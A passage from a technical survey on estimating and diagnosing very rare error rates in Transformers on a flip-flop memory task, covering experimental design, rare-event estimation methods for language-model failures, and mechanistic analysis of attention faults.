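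To find out which seed matters more, a researcher can combine several data seeds with several initialization seeds, as Liu and colleagues did in their five-by-five grid. If the data seed matters more, runs with the same data will have similar glitch rates whatever their starting weights. Such a grid has 25 runs but only five seeds of each kind, and one unlucky data seed can raise the glitch rate in all five runs that use it, so the formulas for independent runs don't apply.

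Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to measure this variation in language models with less compute. They trained 20 models with a billion weights each, changing only the initialization in ten and only the data order in the other ten. Benchmark scores that varied a lot between seeds also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run. *Signal and Noise* concludes that checkpoints can replace extra runs when measuring how noisy a benchmark is. This is risky for glitch rates, because a run that has settled on the exact rule will show no variation between its last checkpoints, even if half of the other seeds would have failed.

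### Choosing the checkpoint in advance

Because the stress error can rise and fall during training, researchers should decide in advance which checkpoint to score. Early stopping, which ends training when held-out performance no longer improves, doesn't help once held-out accuracy reaches 100%, and it can select a poor checkpoint. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trained Transformers to translate English sentences into logical formulas and tested them on new combinations of familiar parts. In some cases, early stopping selected a checkpoint with less than half the accuracy that the same run eventually reached. Turning off early stopping in the original code for this test raised accuracy from 35% to 65%.

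Picking the checkpoint with the best stress score has the opposite fault, because it can make a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model's glitch rate stays at one in 1,000 throughout training. An interim test with 3,500 reads, the size that Liu and colleagues used, would show no errors about 3% of the time. If the errors at different checkpoints were independent, at least one of 100 interim tests would show no errors 95% of the time, so a researcher who kept the best checkpoint would nearly always report a perfect model. Agarwal and colleagues found published comparisons in which some papers reported the highest score during training and others the score at the end. The gap between the two scoring methods was larger than the gap between the programs.

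The simplest rule is to fix the number of training steps before the first run and score only the final checkpoint, as Liu and colleagues did. Anyone who wants to select checkpoints should do so on a separate stress set, use the same procedure for every architecture, and score the chosen checkpoint on new strings. *Don't stop me now* (2026) offers some support for this alternative, reporting that ranking saved checkpoints after training on a validation set by the measure of interest usually works best. But this makes rare strings part of the recipe, even if only for selection, and researchers should report that.

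### Splitting a fixed budget

Once the number of steps is fixed, computing time must be divided between training more models and testing each one longer. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, a baseline run took about ten minutes, including interim tests, and a set of 25 replicates took about 4 GPU-hours. They do not report how long the final test took, but its time per string can be estimated. The interim tests covered about 200,000 strings and took about a fifth of the run, or two minutes, so each string took about 0.6 milliseconds. An estimate based on training time is about one millisecond per string, since a training pass takes roughly three times as long as a test pass.

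The table uses the higher figure and a budget of ten GPU-hours. The last two columns show what a researcher could conclude if no run made an error, assuming reads are independent.

| Sparse strings per run | Minutes per run | Number of runs | Limit on each model's glitch rate | Share of runs without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 59 | 85 in a million | at least 95% |
| 100,000 | 11.7 | 51 | 8.5 in a million | at least 94% |
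| 1 million | 26.7 | 22 | 0.85 in a million | at least 87% |
| 10 million | 177 | 3 | 0.085 in a million | at least 37% |

Increasing the test set from 10,000 to 100,000 strings leaves room for only eight fewer training runs and makes the limit on each model's error rate ten times lower. Increasing it from 1 million to 10 million reduces the number of runs from 22 to 3. Testing uses little of the budget as long as it takes much less time than training, but beyond that point it quickly uses up the rest.

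If the runs do make errors, the variance of their average glitch rate shows where the uncertainty comes from. Miller splits the variance of a test score between the choice of questions and the randomness of repeated answers. With runs in place of questions and reads in place of answers, the formula becomes

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{R}\left(V + \frac{v}{n}\right)$$

where *R* is the number of runs, *n* is the number of reads per run, *V* is the variance of the true glitch rate between runs, and *v* is the variance of a single answer, which for rare errors is almost equal to the average glitch rate *ε*. The formula assumes that each run gets its own test strings. Once *v*/*n* is much smaller than *V*, extra reads no longer help.

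If training a model costs *C* and testing one read costs *c*, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest at

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{v}{V}}$$

Clinical trials pose a similar problem when each therapist treats several patients, and *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* derives the best number of groups from the cost of a group and the cost of each member. For the sparse set, *C*/*c* is about 2.1 million. If the standard deviation between runs is as large as the mean, *v*/*V* is 1/*ε*. At an average glitch rate of one in 100,000, each run then needs about 460,000 reads, or 130,000 strings, which is close to the size of Liu and colleagues' sparse set. At a rate of one in 10,000, each run needs about 41,000 strings. The more the runs differ, the fewer reads each one needs. These figures are only a rough guide because they minimize the uncertainty of the mean. Estimates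 of the share of error-free runs and of the high quantiles depend even more on the number of runs.

Test length can vary between runs. A model with 50 errors in its first 100,000 strings already has a well-measured glitch rate, so the remaining test time is better spent on models that have not yet made an error. If one of those models also makes no errors on a second set of strings, the rule of three applies to the two sets combined.

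## Estimating error rates too low to sample directly

By the rule of three, a model has to answer 3 billion reads without an error to show that its glitch rate is below one in a billion. This is just about feasible for a network as small as the flip-flop baseline, since 3 billion reads from FFL(0.8) take about 31 GPU-hours at one millisecond per string. Measuring the rate to within about 20%, instead of only bounding it, takes 100 billion reads and more than 1,000 GPU-hours for a single model. A large language model needs far more compute per trial.

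A stress set avoids the need for so many samples if some setting of the generator makes the failures common. When no simple setting does, the tester needs a method that finds failures and tracks how improbable they were.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, first stated this problem for language models. They ask how often a model's output will have some property when its inputs come from an exactly specified random process. In their experiments, the property was that a particular token received the highest logit, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. They tested Transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2<sup>32</sup> random inputs (about 4.3 billion), but they allowed the estimation methods only 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536). With that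 budget, direct sampling would produce less than one hit on average for a token with a probability of one in 100,000. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling.

### Importance sampling with a searched proposal

Importance sampling, the method that reweights whole strings, doesn't need a ready-made stress set. A tester can design the second distribution *Q*, called the proposal, to be rich in failures. If *P* is the original distribution and *f*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *N* strings is

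$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

These weights were useless for the sparse set, but a proposal that changes only the instructions that create the rare case works much better. Suppose a tester wants to know how often the last read of an FFL(0.8) string both comes after a gap of 100 or more and gets a wrong answer. The tester can generate ordinary strings with no writes in the 100 instructions before the last read. Every such string has the same weight, 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.7 in 100,000. If the model fails on 100 out of 10,000 of them, the estimate is 2.7 in 10 million, with a standard error of about 10%. Direct sampling would need about 380 million strings to be as precise.

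This shortcut requires someone to already suspect long gaps. The proposal never produces a string with a write near the end, so it can't reveal failures on such strings. For the formula to be correct on average, *Q* must give some probability to every failure that *P* can produce.

The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal automatically. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to school maths problems built from templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in their names and numbers. The method draws problems from the current proposal and keeps those that the model gets wrong. It then makes the names and numbers in those problems more likely, after correcting for how often the proposal produced them, and repeats. The final estimate uses a mixture of the learned proposal and the original distribution, which prevents any weight from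 becoming enormous.

The method needs fewer model runs because failures cluster. On one template, 82% of the errors of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The largest saving was on another template, where the search cut the number of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by a factor of 156. For a Qwen model, the saving rose from 3.7-fold to 16-fold when the researchers took a majority vote over 16 answers instead of 4, because voting removes scattered errors and leaves the systematic ones.

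Despite its title, the paper mostly measured failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, well above the one in 100,000 that "five nines" (99.999% accuracy) allows. The search also can't start without failures, because the proposal doesn't change after a round that contains none. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template that produced too few errors.

Of the published methods, this one fits a flip-flop generator best. A tester could describe each string by a few parameters, such as the gap before the last read, the number of writes before that gap, and whether the last two writes stored different bits. The search would adjust only these parameters, and the original generator would fill in the rest. The weight then depends on a handful of probabilities instead of 254. The search could start from a stress distribution so that the first round contains failures.

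Wu and Hilton instead used the model's logits to guide their search. One of their methods makes random changes to an input and favours those that raise the target token's logit. This works even before the search has found a failure, because the logit shows whether an input is getting closer to one.

### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation doesn't look for failures at all. It records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the failure region. In the simplest version, the recorded value is the margin *m*, the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target wins when *m* is above zero. If *m* has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and follows a normal distribution, then

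$$P(m > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives about one in a billion, and a few thousand inputs are enough to estimate both numbers.

The estimate can be far too low if the assumed shape of the curve is wrong. A Student *t* distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation looks similar near the centre but has heavier tails. If the margin follows that distribution, the true probability is about 27 in a million, or 27,000 times the estimate.

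Wu and Hilton's more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition, makes weaker assumptions about the distribution's shape. It takes the activation vector just before the logits, rescales it so that its components are uncorrelated, and splits it into a part *a* that points towards the target token and a remainder *b*. It then combines every *a* with every *b* and counts how many combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The method treats *a* and *b* as independent, but they can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the method systematically overestimates the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

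One advantage of extrapolation over any search is that it can estimate an error rate without finding a failure. Suppose a model fails only when the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary, starts with 40 zero bits. Wu and Hilton discuss hash functions as a hard case of this kind. A search can do no better than trying inputs at random, because finding an input that almost causes a failure doesn't help find one that does. But someone who treats the bits of the hash as fair coin flips can immediately estimate the failure rate as 2<sup>−40</sup>, or about one in a trillion.

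On the flip-flop task, the natural margin is the logit of the wrong bit minus that of the right one. It is safer to fit a separate curve for each range of gaps and weight the results by how common each range is than to fit one curve to all reads. More than 99% of the reads in FFL(0.8) have gaps under 50, so a single curve would describe those reads and miss a separate problem with long gaps.

### Multilevel splitting

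Multilevel splitting approaches the failure region in stages. It needs a score *s*(*x*) that rises as an input gets closer to failure, such as the margin of the wrong bit at the last read, and a ladder of thresholds *L*<sub>1</sub> < *L*<sub>2</sub> < … < *L<sub>K</sub>*, the last of which marks failure. The small probability then becomes a product of larger ones:

$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

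For the flip-flop task, the tester could begin with 1,000 ordinary strings and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among those 100 becomes the first threshold. The tester then copies the survivors until there are 1,000 strings again and changes each copy at random, for example by redrawing some of its instructions from the generator. If a change takes the score below the threshold, the tester undoes it. The 100 highest-scoring new strings set the next threshold in the same way, and the process repeats. If five thresholds each keep one string in ten, and one in ten of the final group are failures, the estimated error rate is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million.

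With 1,000 independent strings at each of the six levels, the relative standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{6 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 1000}} \approx 23\%$$

Direct sampling would need about 19 million strings to match the precision this method reaches with 6,000. In practice the copies resemble their parents, so each one needs several rounds of changes. Ten rounds per copy would raise the total to about 51,000, still hundreds of times fewer than direct sampling would need.

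*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies splitting to complete prompts. Text is hard to change in small steps, so the method makes small changes to a list of random numbers and turns the list into a prompt using a second model's token vectors. It needs only the answers of the model under test. Eshra and colleagues tested 10 open-weight models for answers that were far too long or repetitive, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for length only. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. However, the probabilities apply to these artificial prompts and changed substantially with the choice of second model. Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models under equal conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

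Parulekar and Liu instead apply splitting to a model's activations, using a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to ordinary activations. They tested it on Wu and Hilton's three models, with 256 target tokens whose probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The importance-sampling searches often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting had less bias than quadratic logit decomposition, although its errors varied more from token to token. However, an activation that splitting reaches may not correspond to any real input.

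### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Which method came out best depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, it is

$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinity. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu replace the loss with

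$$\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\delta)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant *δ* keeps the penalty for a zero finite, and *α* sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At *α* = 2 and *δ* = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. At *α* = 1.5, it penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high. The rule is *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

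When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting gave the best results on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it usually overestimated. The choice of method therefore depends on which error is worse for the tester. The true probabilities were themselves estimated by sampling, so they are uncertain for the rarest tokens. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, which leaves a standard error of 48%.

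### Weighted ensembles and other methods for random outputs

Language models usually pick their next token at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer 10,000 times and then a harmful one. Several methods estimate the probability of a rare answer to a fixed prompt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling. Its proposal is an "unsafe" version of the model, created by adding a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely. On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples of the altered model generally matched those from 10,000 samples of the original. Some of the paper's estimates are far too small to check by sampling the original model, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4. A reworded version of that request had an estimated probability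 of 1.5 in 1,000, so a tiny probability for one wording is weak evidence about other wordings.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow a technique from statistical physics. They multiply the probability of each text by e<sup>−*λφ*</sup>, where *φ* is a measured property such as reading difficulty, and combine samples taken at several values of *λ*. They demonstrate the technique on a small model trained on children's stories.

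Weighted ensemble sampling estimates rare failure rates without altering the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to fail. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and 5 of them show signs of trouble. The method copies those 5 until there are 50, with a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001 each, and thins the other 95 to 50, with a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019 each. Each group keeps its total weight, and the model then continues every answer. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the answers that fail. It is correct on average however the researcher forms the groups, but good groups make it much less variable.

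In the main example, about a million direct samples from a 33-million-weight story model, all starting from a harmless opening, included only 13 toxic stories. This gives a reference probability of about 1.24 in 100,000, with a standard error of 28%. One of the better versions of the method gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, but the reference value is uncertain enough that the close match is partly luck. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than the probability itself, and the method was only about as accurate as direct sampling with twice as many samples. On Llama-3.1-8B, it came closer to the reference values than two rival methods in the three categories of harmful request that the main text reports, but those probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, which direct sampling can measure.

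The weighted ensembles showed their clearest advantage when the definition of failure changed. Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. The better weighted ensembles gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference value, while the two competing methods, whose proposals targeted the original definition, gave estimates about 60% too low.

### Forecasts from the largest probabilities

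Jones and colleagues don't estimate the rate of one event. They forecast how bad the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test query, they measure the probability *p* that the model misbehaves, and convert it to a score *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

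Here *ψ<sub>n</sub>* is the score that one query in *n* exceeds. The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extends the line. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10<sup>−6</sup>. Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the exponent by a quarter, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has a probability above 10<sup>−4.5</sup>, and one in 100,000 has a probability above about 10<sup>−3.4</sup>.

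Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse tests. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. Angell and colleagues offer their estimates as a replacement for this measure.

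The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) show that predictions can be far off even when they are based on real traffic. At OpenAI, they had unreleased models answer earlier users' conversations, counted the misbehaviour directly, and compared the rates with those after release. Over 60 comparisons, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of one behaviour per 100,000 conversations, and the actual number was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so better statistics of the tail would not have corrected it.

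### Failures that the method does not anticipate

Importance sampling can miss a kind of failure even when its estimates are correct on average. Suppose a model has two faults. The search for failures finds one, which causes an error in one string in a million, but misses the other, which is ten times as common. The tester then draws 10,000 strings, 10% of them from the original distribution as a precaution. Those 1,000 strings have only a 1% chance of containing the second fault. In 99 runs out of 100, the estimate will be about one in a million, with a small standard error, when the true rate is 11 in a million. In the remaining run, one failure with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about one in 1,000.

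Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. A good proposal has to produce failures often and cover the different ways they arise, and these aims can conflict. Splitting can also miss a fault that appears suddenly, because strings close to it have low scores and drop out at the first threshold. Fitted curves miss a fault that left no trace in the data they were fitted to.

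Methods that treat the input as random suit a flip-flop test best, because the generator is known exactly and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. These methods are the cross-entropy search, splitting over strings, and margin curves for separate ranges of gaps. The methods of Angell and Dorman need a model that writes open-ended text at random. Weighted ensembles could work if the flip-flop generator, not the model, extended the unfinished strings. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues would also apply, since the softmax gives a probability for the wrong bit at every read, and an error occurs when that probability exceeds one half. In their tests, forecasts of how often a probability would cross such a threshold were typically off by a factor of six or seven.

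A tester can try any of these methods on a model with an error rate near one in 100,000 before relying on the method at one in a billion. At the higher rate, 10 million direct samples provide about 100 errors for comparison. If the method searches over real strings, the tester can confirm each failure by running the string again and checking the answer. An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence, so it should be accompanied by an ordinary test with its 3/*n* limit.

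## Finding out why a model makes rare errors

A glitch rate shows how often a model fails but not why. It makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check. A tester first rules out faults in the scoring and the code, then checks that the architecture can solve the task at the tested length, and then sorts the errors by dependency length and number of writes. The resulting pattern suggests possible causes, which the tester can compare with the model's attention. Finally, the tester can change one component and measure the glitch rate again.

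### Faults in the scoring and the code

When a model makes only one error in 100,000 reads, a small bug could account for all of its errors. The scoring code is easy to test because a few lines of code can solve the flip-flop task perfectly. The scoring code should report no errors for that program on any test set, and an error on every read for a program that always outputs the wrong bit.

The network's own code is harder to check, because faults in attention often produce wrong numbers without an error message. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) classifies such faults, including errors in the masks that hide later tokens. It cites a fault in low-level code that made ChatGPT produce nonsense in February 2024. A simple precaution is to rerun each failing string on its own and in 64-bit arithmetic. If the answer changes, the error probably came from a bug or from rounding when the two bits were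 nearly tied.

Number formats can also cause failures that look like forgetting. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) examines ALiBi, the position encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Once the penalty exceeds about 87, the resulting exponential is too small for the usual 32-bit format, and the attention weight becomes zero. In the 560-million-weight version of the language model BLOOM, the head with the steepest penalty should give zero weight to tokens more than about 124 positions back. With ALiBi's usual slopes for eight heads, two heads would reach this cutoff within a flip-flop string of 512 tokens, at distances of about 175 and 349. A weight that small would be useless even in a more precise format, so the tester should check the slopes as well as the number format.

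### Whether the task is solvable at the tested length

The two-layer construction settles this question for flip-flop strings of 512 tokens, but not for longer strings. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical guarantee that Transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a program in C-RASP, a small language based on counting earlier symbols. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) cites a proof that the flip-flop has no such program. Roughly, counting gives the number of times each bit was written but not which write came last. Checking a plan involves the same difficulty, because whether a condition holds can depend on the last action that changed it.

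*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) provides an efficient procedure for deciding whether a finite automaton's language has a C-RASP program, so testers with a different task can check theirs before training a model. In the paper's experiments, Transformers generalized to much longer strings on languages that have such a program, and their accuracy collapsed on languages that don't. Testers can therefore expect errors on flip-flop strings longer than those in training, but the theory does not explain errors at 512 tokens.

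### Sorting errors by gap and number of writes

Sparse strings have long gaps and few writes, while dense strings have short gaps and many writes, so comparing the two sets can't separate the effects of distance and crowding. A tester can separate them by building strings for each combination of, say, gaps of 10, 50 and 100 instructions and totals of 1, 10 and 100 writes. Distance matters if errors increase with the gap when the number of writes is fixed, and crowding matters if they increase with the number of writes when the gap is fixed.

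The choice of bits also affects what the test can detect. A model that retrieves the wrong write still gives the right answer about half the time, because that write often stores the same bit as the correct one. If every earlier write stores the opposite bit from the last one, retrieving any of them produces a wrong answer, so the test detects the error.

The simplest explanation for errors over long gaps is that the model uses only the most recent tokens. Suppose it sees the last 50 instructions, copies the bit from the latest write or read among them, and guesses if there is none. The definition of FFL(*p*) gives its expected results:

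| Test set | Expected glitch rate |
|---|---|
| Held-out, FFL(0.8) | about 6 in a million |
| Sparse, FFL(0.98) | about 16% |
| Dense, FFL(0.1) | practically zero |

This model would usually pass the held-out test, since it would average only 0.15 errors in 26,508 reads. But it would make no errors on dense strings, where the real Transformers failed. It could also only guess beyond its window, whereas the real models got most long-gap reads right and made errors at many dependency lengths. Liu and colleagues therefore rejected this explanation as insufficient.

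### Attention dilution

The softmax gives every earlier position some weight, so a longer string has more places for attention to leak to. Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how sharp attention can be. Suppose all scores lie between −*s* and *s*. The largest possible weight occurs when one position has a score of *s* and the other *T* − 1 positions have −*s*:

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+(T-1)e^{-s}} = 1-\frac{T-1}{T-1+e^{2s}}$$

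For *s* = 5, e<sup>2*s*</sup> is about 22,000. A single position can then get almost all the attention in a 512-token string, but only half of it in a string of 22,000 tokens.

| Limit on the scores | *T* = 64 | *T* = 512 | *T* = 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 2 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| *s* = 3 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| *s* = 5 | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Real attention heads vary widely on this measure. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) ran Google's Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of program code and measured the gap between each head's highest and lowest scores. The average gap was 5.69, which corresponds to an *s* of about 2.8, and the largest was 14.78. By the formula, a head with the average gap could give at most 7% of its attention to any one token at that length, while the head with the largest gap could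 give more than 99%. An *s* of 5 is therefore realistic for a fairly sharp head.

However, dilution does not have to change the answer. Attention adds up value vectors, and training can make the value of an ignored token zero. Suppose a stored 1 has the value +1 and a stored 0 has the value −1. If the last write gets only 2% of the attention and ignored tokens get the rest, the sum is +0.02 or −0.02. The sum still has the correct sign, and the network's later steps can scale it up.

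Other writes are more likely to cause errors because their values are not zero. Suppose the last write's score exceeds that of every earlier write by 3. It then has as much weight as about 20 (e<sup>3</sup>) earlier writes combined. At the end of a typical training string, with 25 earlier writes, the answer is wrong only if at least 23 of them stored the opposite bit, which happens about once in 100,000 strings. At the end of a typical dense string, with 114 earlier writes, the answer is wrong if at least 68 of them stored the opposite bit, which happens in about 2.5% of strings.

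This simple model can explain both the near-perfect held-out accuracy and the frequent errors on dense strings. It doesn't explain the errors on sparse strings, because those have even fewer competing writes than training strings. It could explain them only if the ignored tokens also left small traces that add up. Liu and colleagues likewise offer dilution only as a possible cause of the dense errors.

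Veličković and colleagues showed the loss of accuracy on a different task. They trained a single attention head to find the largest number in a list of up to 16 and report its label, one of ten. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 numbers to 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to guessing. Sharpening the attention at test time raised accuracy with 1,024 numbers only to 57.7%. But dilution may not be the only reason for the decline. The numbers were random values between 0 and 1, so in longer lists the largest was also harder to tell apart from the second largest.

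### Position errors

Even perfectly sharp attention fails if it falls on the wrong position. Liu and colleagues analyse this problem in a one-layer, one-head Transformer on a simplified flip-flop task with three symbols: write 0, write 1 and ignore. The model's linear position encoding adds a coordinate proportional to the position number.

The score that the last symbol, at position *T*, gives to position *j* is then the sum of a content term, two terms that mix content with position, and a term proportional to *T* × *j*. For positions near the end of the string, this last term grows like *T*<sup>2</sup>, while the others grow no faster than *T*. In a long enough string, it therefore outweighs the others unless its coefficient is exactly zero.

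Two strings show why the coefficient can be neither positive nor negative:

- The first string has a write at the start, followed only by ignores. The right position is the first one. If the coefficient is positive, the last ignore eventually gets a higher score.
- The second string has a write at the start, a long run of ignores, a write of the other bit and one final ignore. The right position is now the second write. If the coefficient is negative, the first write eventually gets a higher score.

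A zero coefficient is necessary for success at every length, but a model can pass many tests with a value slightly off zero. Take the scoring rule

$$\text{score}(j) = 0.1\,T\,w_j + 0.05\,j + \kappa\,T\,j$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a write and 0 for an ignore. With *κ* = 0, the latest write always wins. With *κ* = 0.0001, the first string goes wrong from a length of 502, and with *κ* = −0.0001, the second goes wrong from 501. Training on these two kinds of string at lengths up to 500 would not reveal either fault.

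This proof doesn't cover the six-layer baseline, and Liu and colleagues do not prove that training gets stuck at such solutions. But a position fault is easy to look for, because the tester can move a write and its read together through the string while keeping the gap and the number of earlier writes the same. If the error rate changes, absolute position matters. *Unique Hard Attention* suggests that encodings with a bias towards recent tokens, such as ALiBi, help because they make it easier to choose the latest of several similar writes. However, this bias also shortens the model's reach, as the blindness problem shows.

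### Attention patterns in trained networks

Liu and colleagues found a position fault of this kind in a trained network with one layer, one head and linear positions. They trained it on strings of 500 symbols, half of them writes, and tested it on a string of 834 symbols with a write at the start, 32 ignores, a second write and 800 more ignores. For a while after the second write, the model correctly attended to it. Further along, its attention shifted away, and by the end it attended only to recent symbols that held no bit.

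The penalty for diffuse attention made some one-layer models focus on the last write, as intended, but others focused just as firmly on an early write that a later one had replaced. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because early positions are visible from more places in the string, so the model has more opportunities to learn to use them. The fault was much more common after training on strings with 50% ignores than on strings with 90%.

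In some models without the penalty, on the other hand, the output was right even though the highest attention weight fell on an irrelevant symbol. This can happen because a symbol's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its weight. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.3. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights by the lengths of the value vectors, the correct symbol had the largest product.

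Attention patterns other than the tidy one can also be correct. A model could spread its attention over every write that stored the same bit as the last one and still give the right answer. The tidiness of an attention map is therefore weak evidence of whether the model's rule is sound or faulty.

Attention maps are most informative when a weight is close to zero. In a model with one layer and one head, a zero weight on a symbol proves that the symbol's value did not contribute to the output. In a deeper network, information about the symbol could still have reached the output through another position or head. A tester who finds suspicious attention in a deep network therefore needs to intervene on the network.

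### Replacing internal values

Activation patching is a way to test whether a network uses a particular internal value. The tester runs two inputs with different answers, then repeats the second run with some internal values copied from the first. If the answer moves towards the first input's answer, those values influenced it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, measure the shift as

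$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{second}}}{D_{\text{first}}-D_{\text{second}}}$$

where *D* is the log-probability of the first input's answer minus that of the second's. A value near 0 means that the copied values made no difference, and a value near 1 means that they restored the first answer.

For a flip-flop glitch, a good pair is a string the model gets wrong and a copy, with one earlier write changed to an ignore, that it gets right. Both strings have the same correct answer, so *D* should compare the right bit with the wrong one. The tester can copy the output of one attention head at a time from the successful run into the failing run and see which heads fix the answer.

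Li and colleagues trained language models to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements, and found two mechanisms. In one, successive layers combined ever longer stretches of the sequence. In the other, the network computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then narrowed down the order of the objects by combining stretches in a similar way. Both kinds of model did well at about the training length, but the first generally remained accurate on longer sequences.

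Models could differ in their mechanism even if their training differed only in the order of the data. A tester should examine several replicates before attributing a glitch to the architecture, because a model trained with another seed may have a different fault. Li and colleagues also stress that the patterns they looked for are necessary but not sufficient evidence of a mechanism.

### Changing one component

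Once a tester suspects a cause, the next step is to change only the component responsible. For dilution, the tester can do this without retraining by multiplying one head's scores by 1.5 at test time. In the simple model of competing writes, this would raise the last write's lead from 3 to 4.5. The last write would then outweigh 90 earlier writes instead of 20, and almost all the dense errors would disappear. If the head instead attends most to the wrong write, sharper attention will make the error worse.

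Theory suggests how the multiplier should change with length. In the dilution formula, a weight of one half requires *s* = ½ ln(*T* − 1), so the scores have to grow with the logarithm of the length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, reach the same growth rate in a simplified model with *n* tokens. Each token has a score of 1 with itself and *ρ* with every other token, and all scores are multiplied by *γ* ln *n*. The critical value is

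$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Attention spreads almost evenly over all tokens below this threshold, while above it each token attends only to itself. Some language models already use logarithmic scaling, but the theory assumes that tokens serve directly as queries, keys and values, without learned matrices. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single factor can't suit every head, which is a reason to test heads separately.

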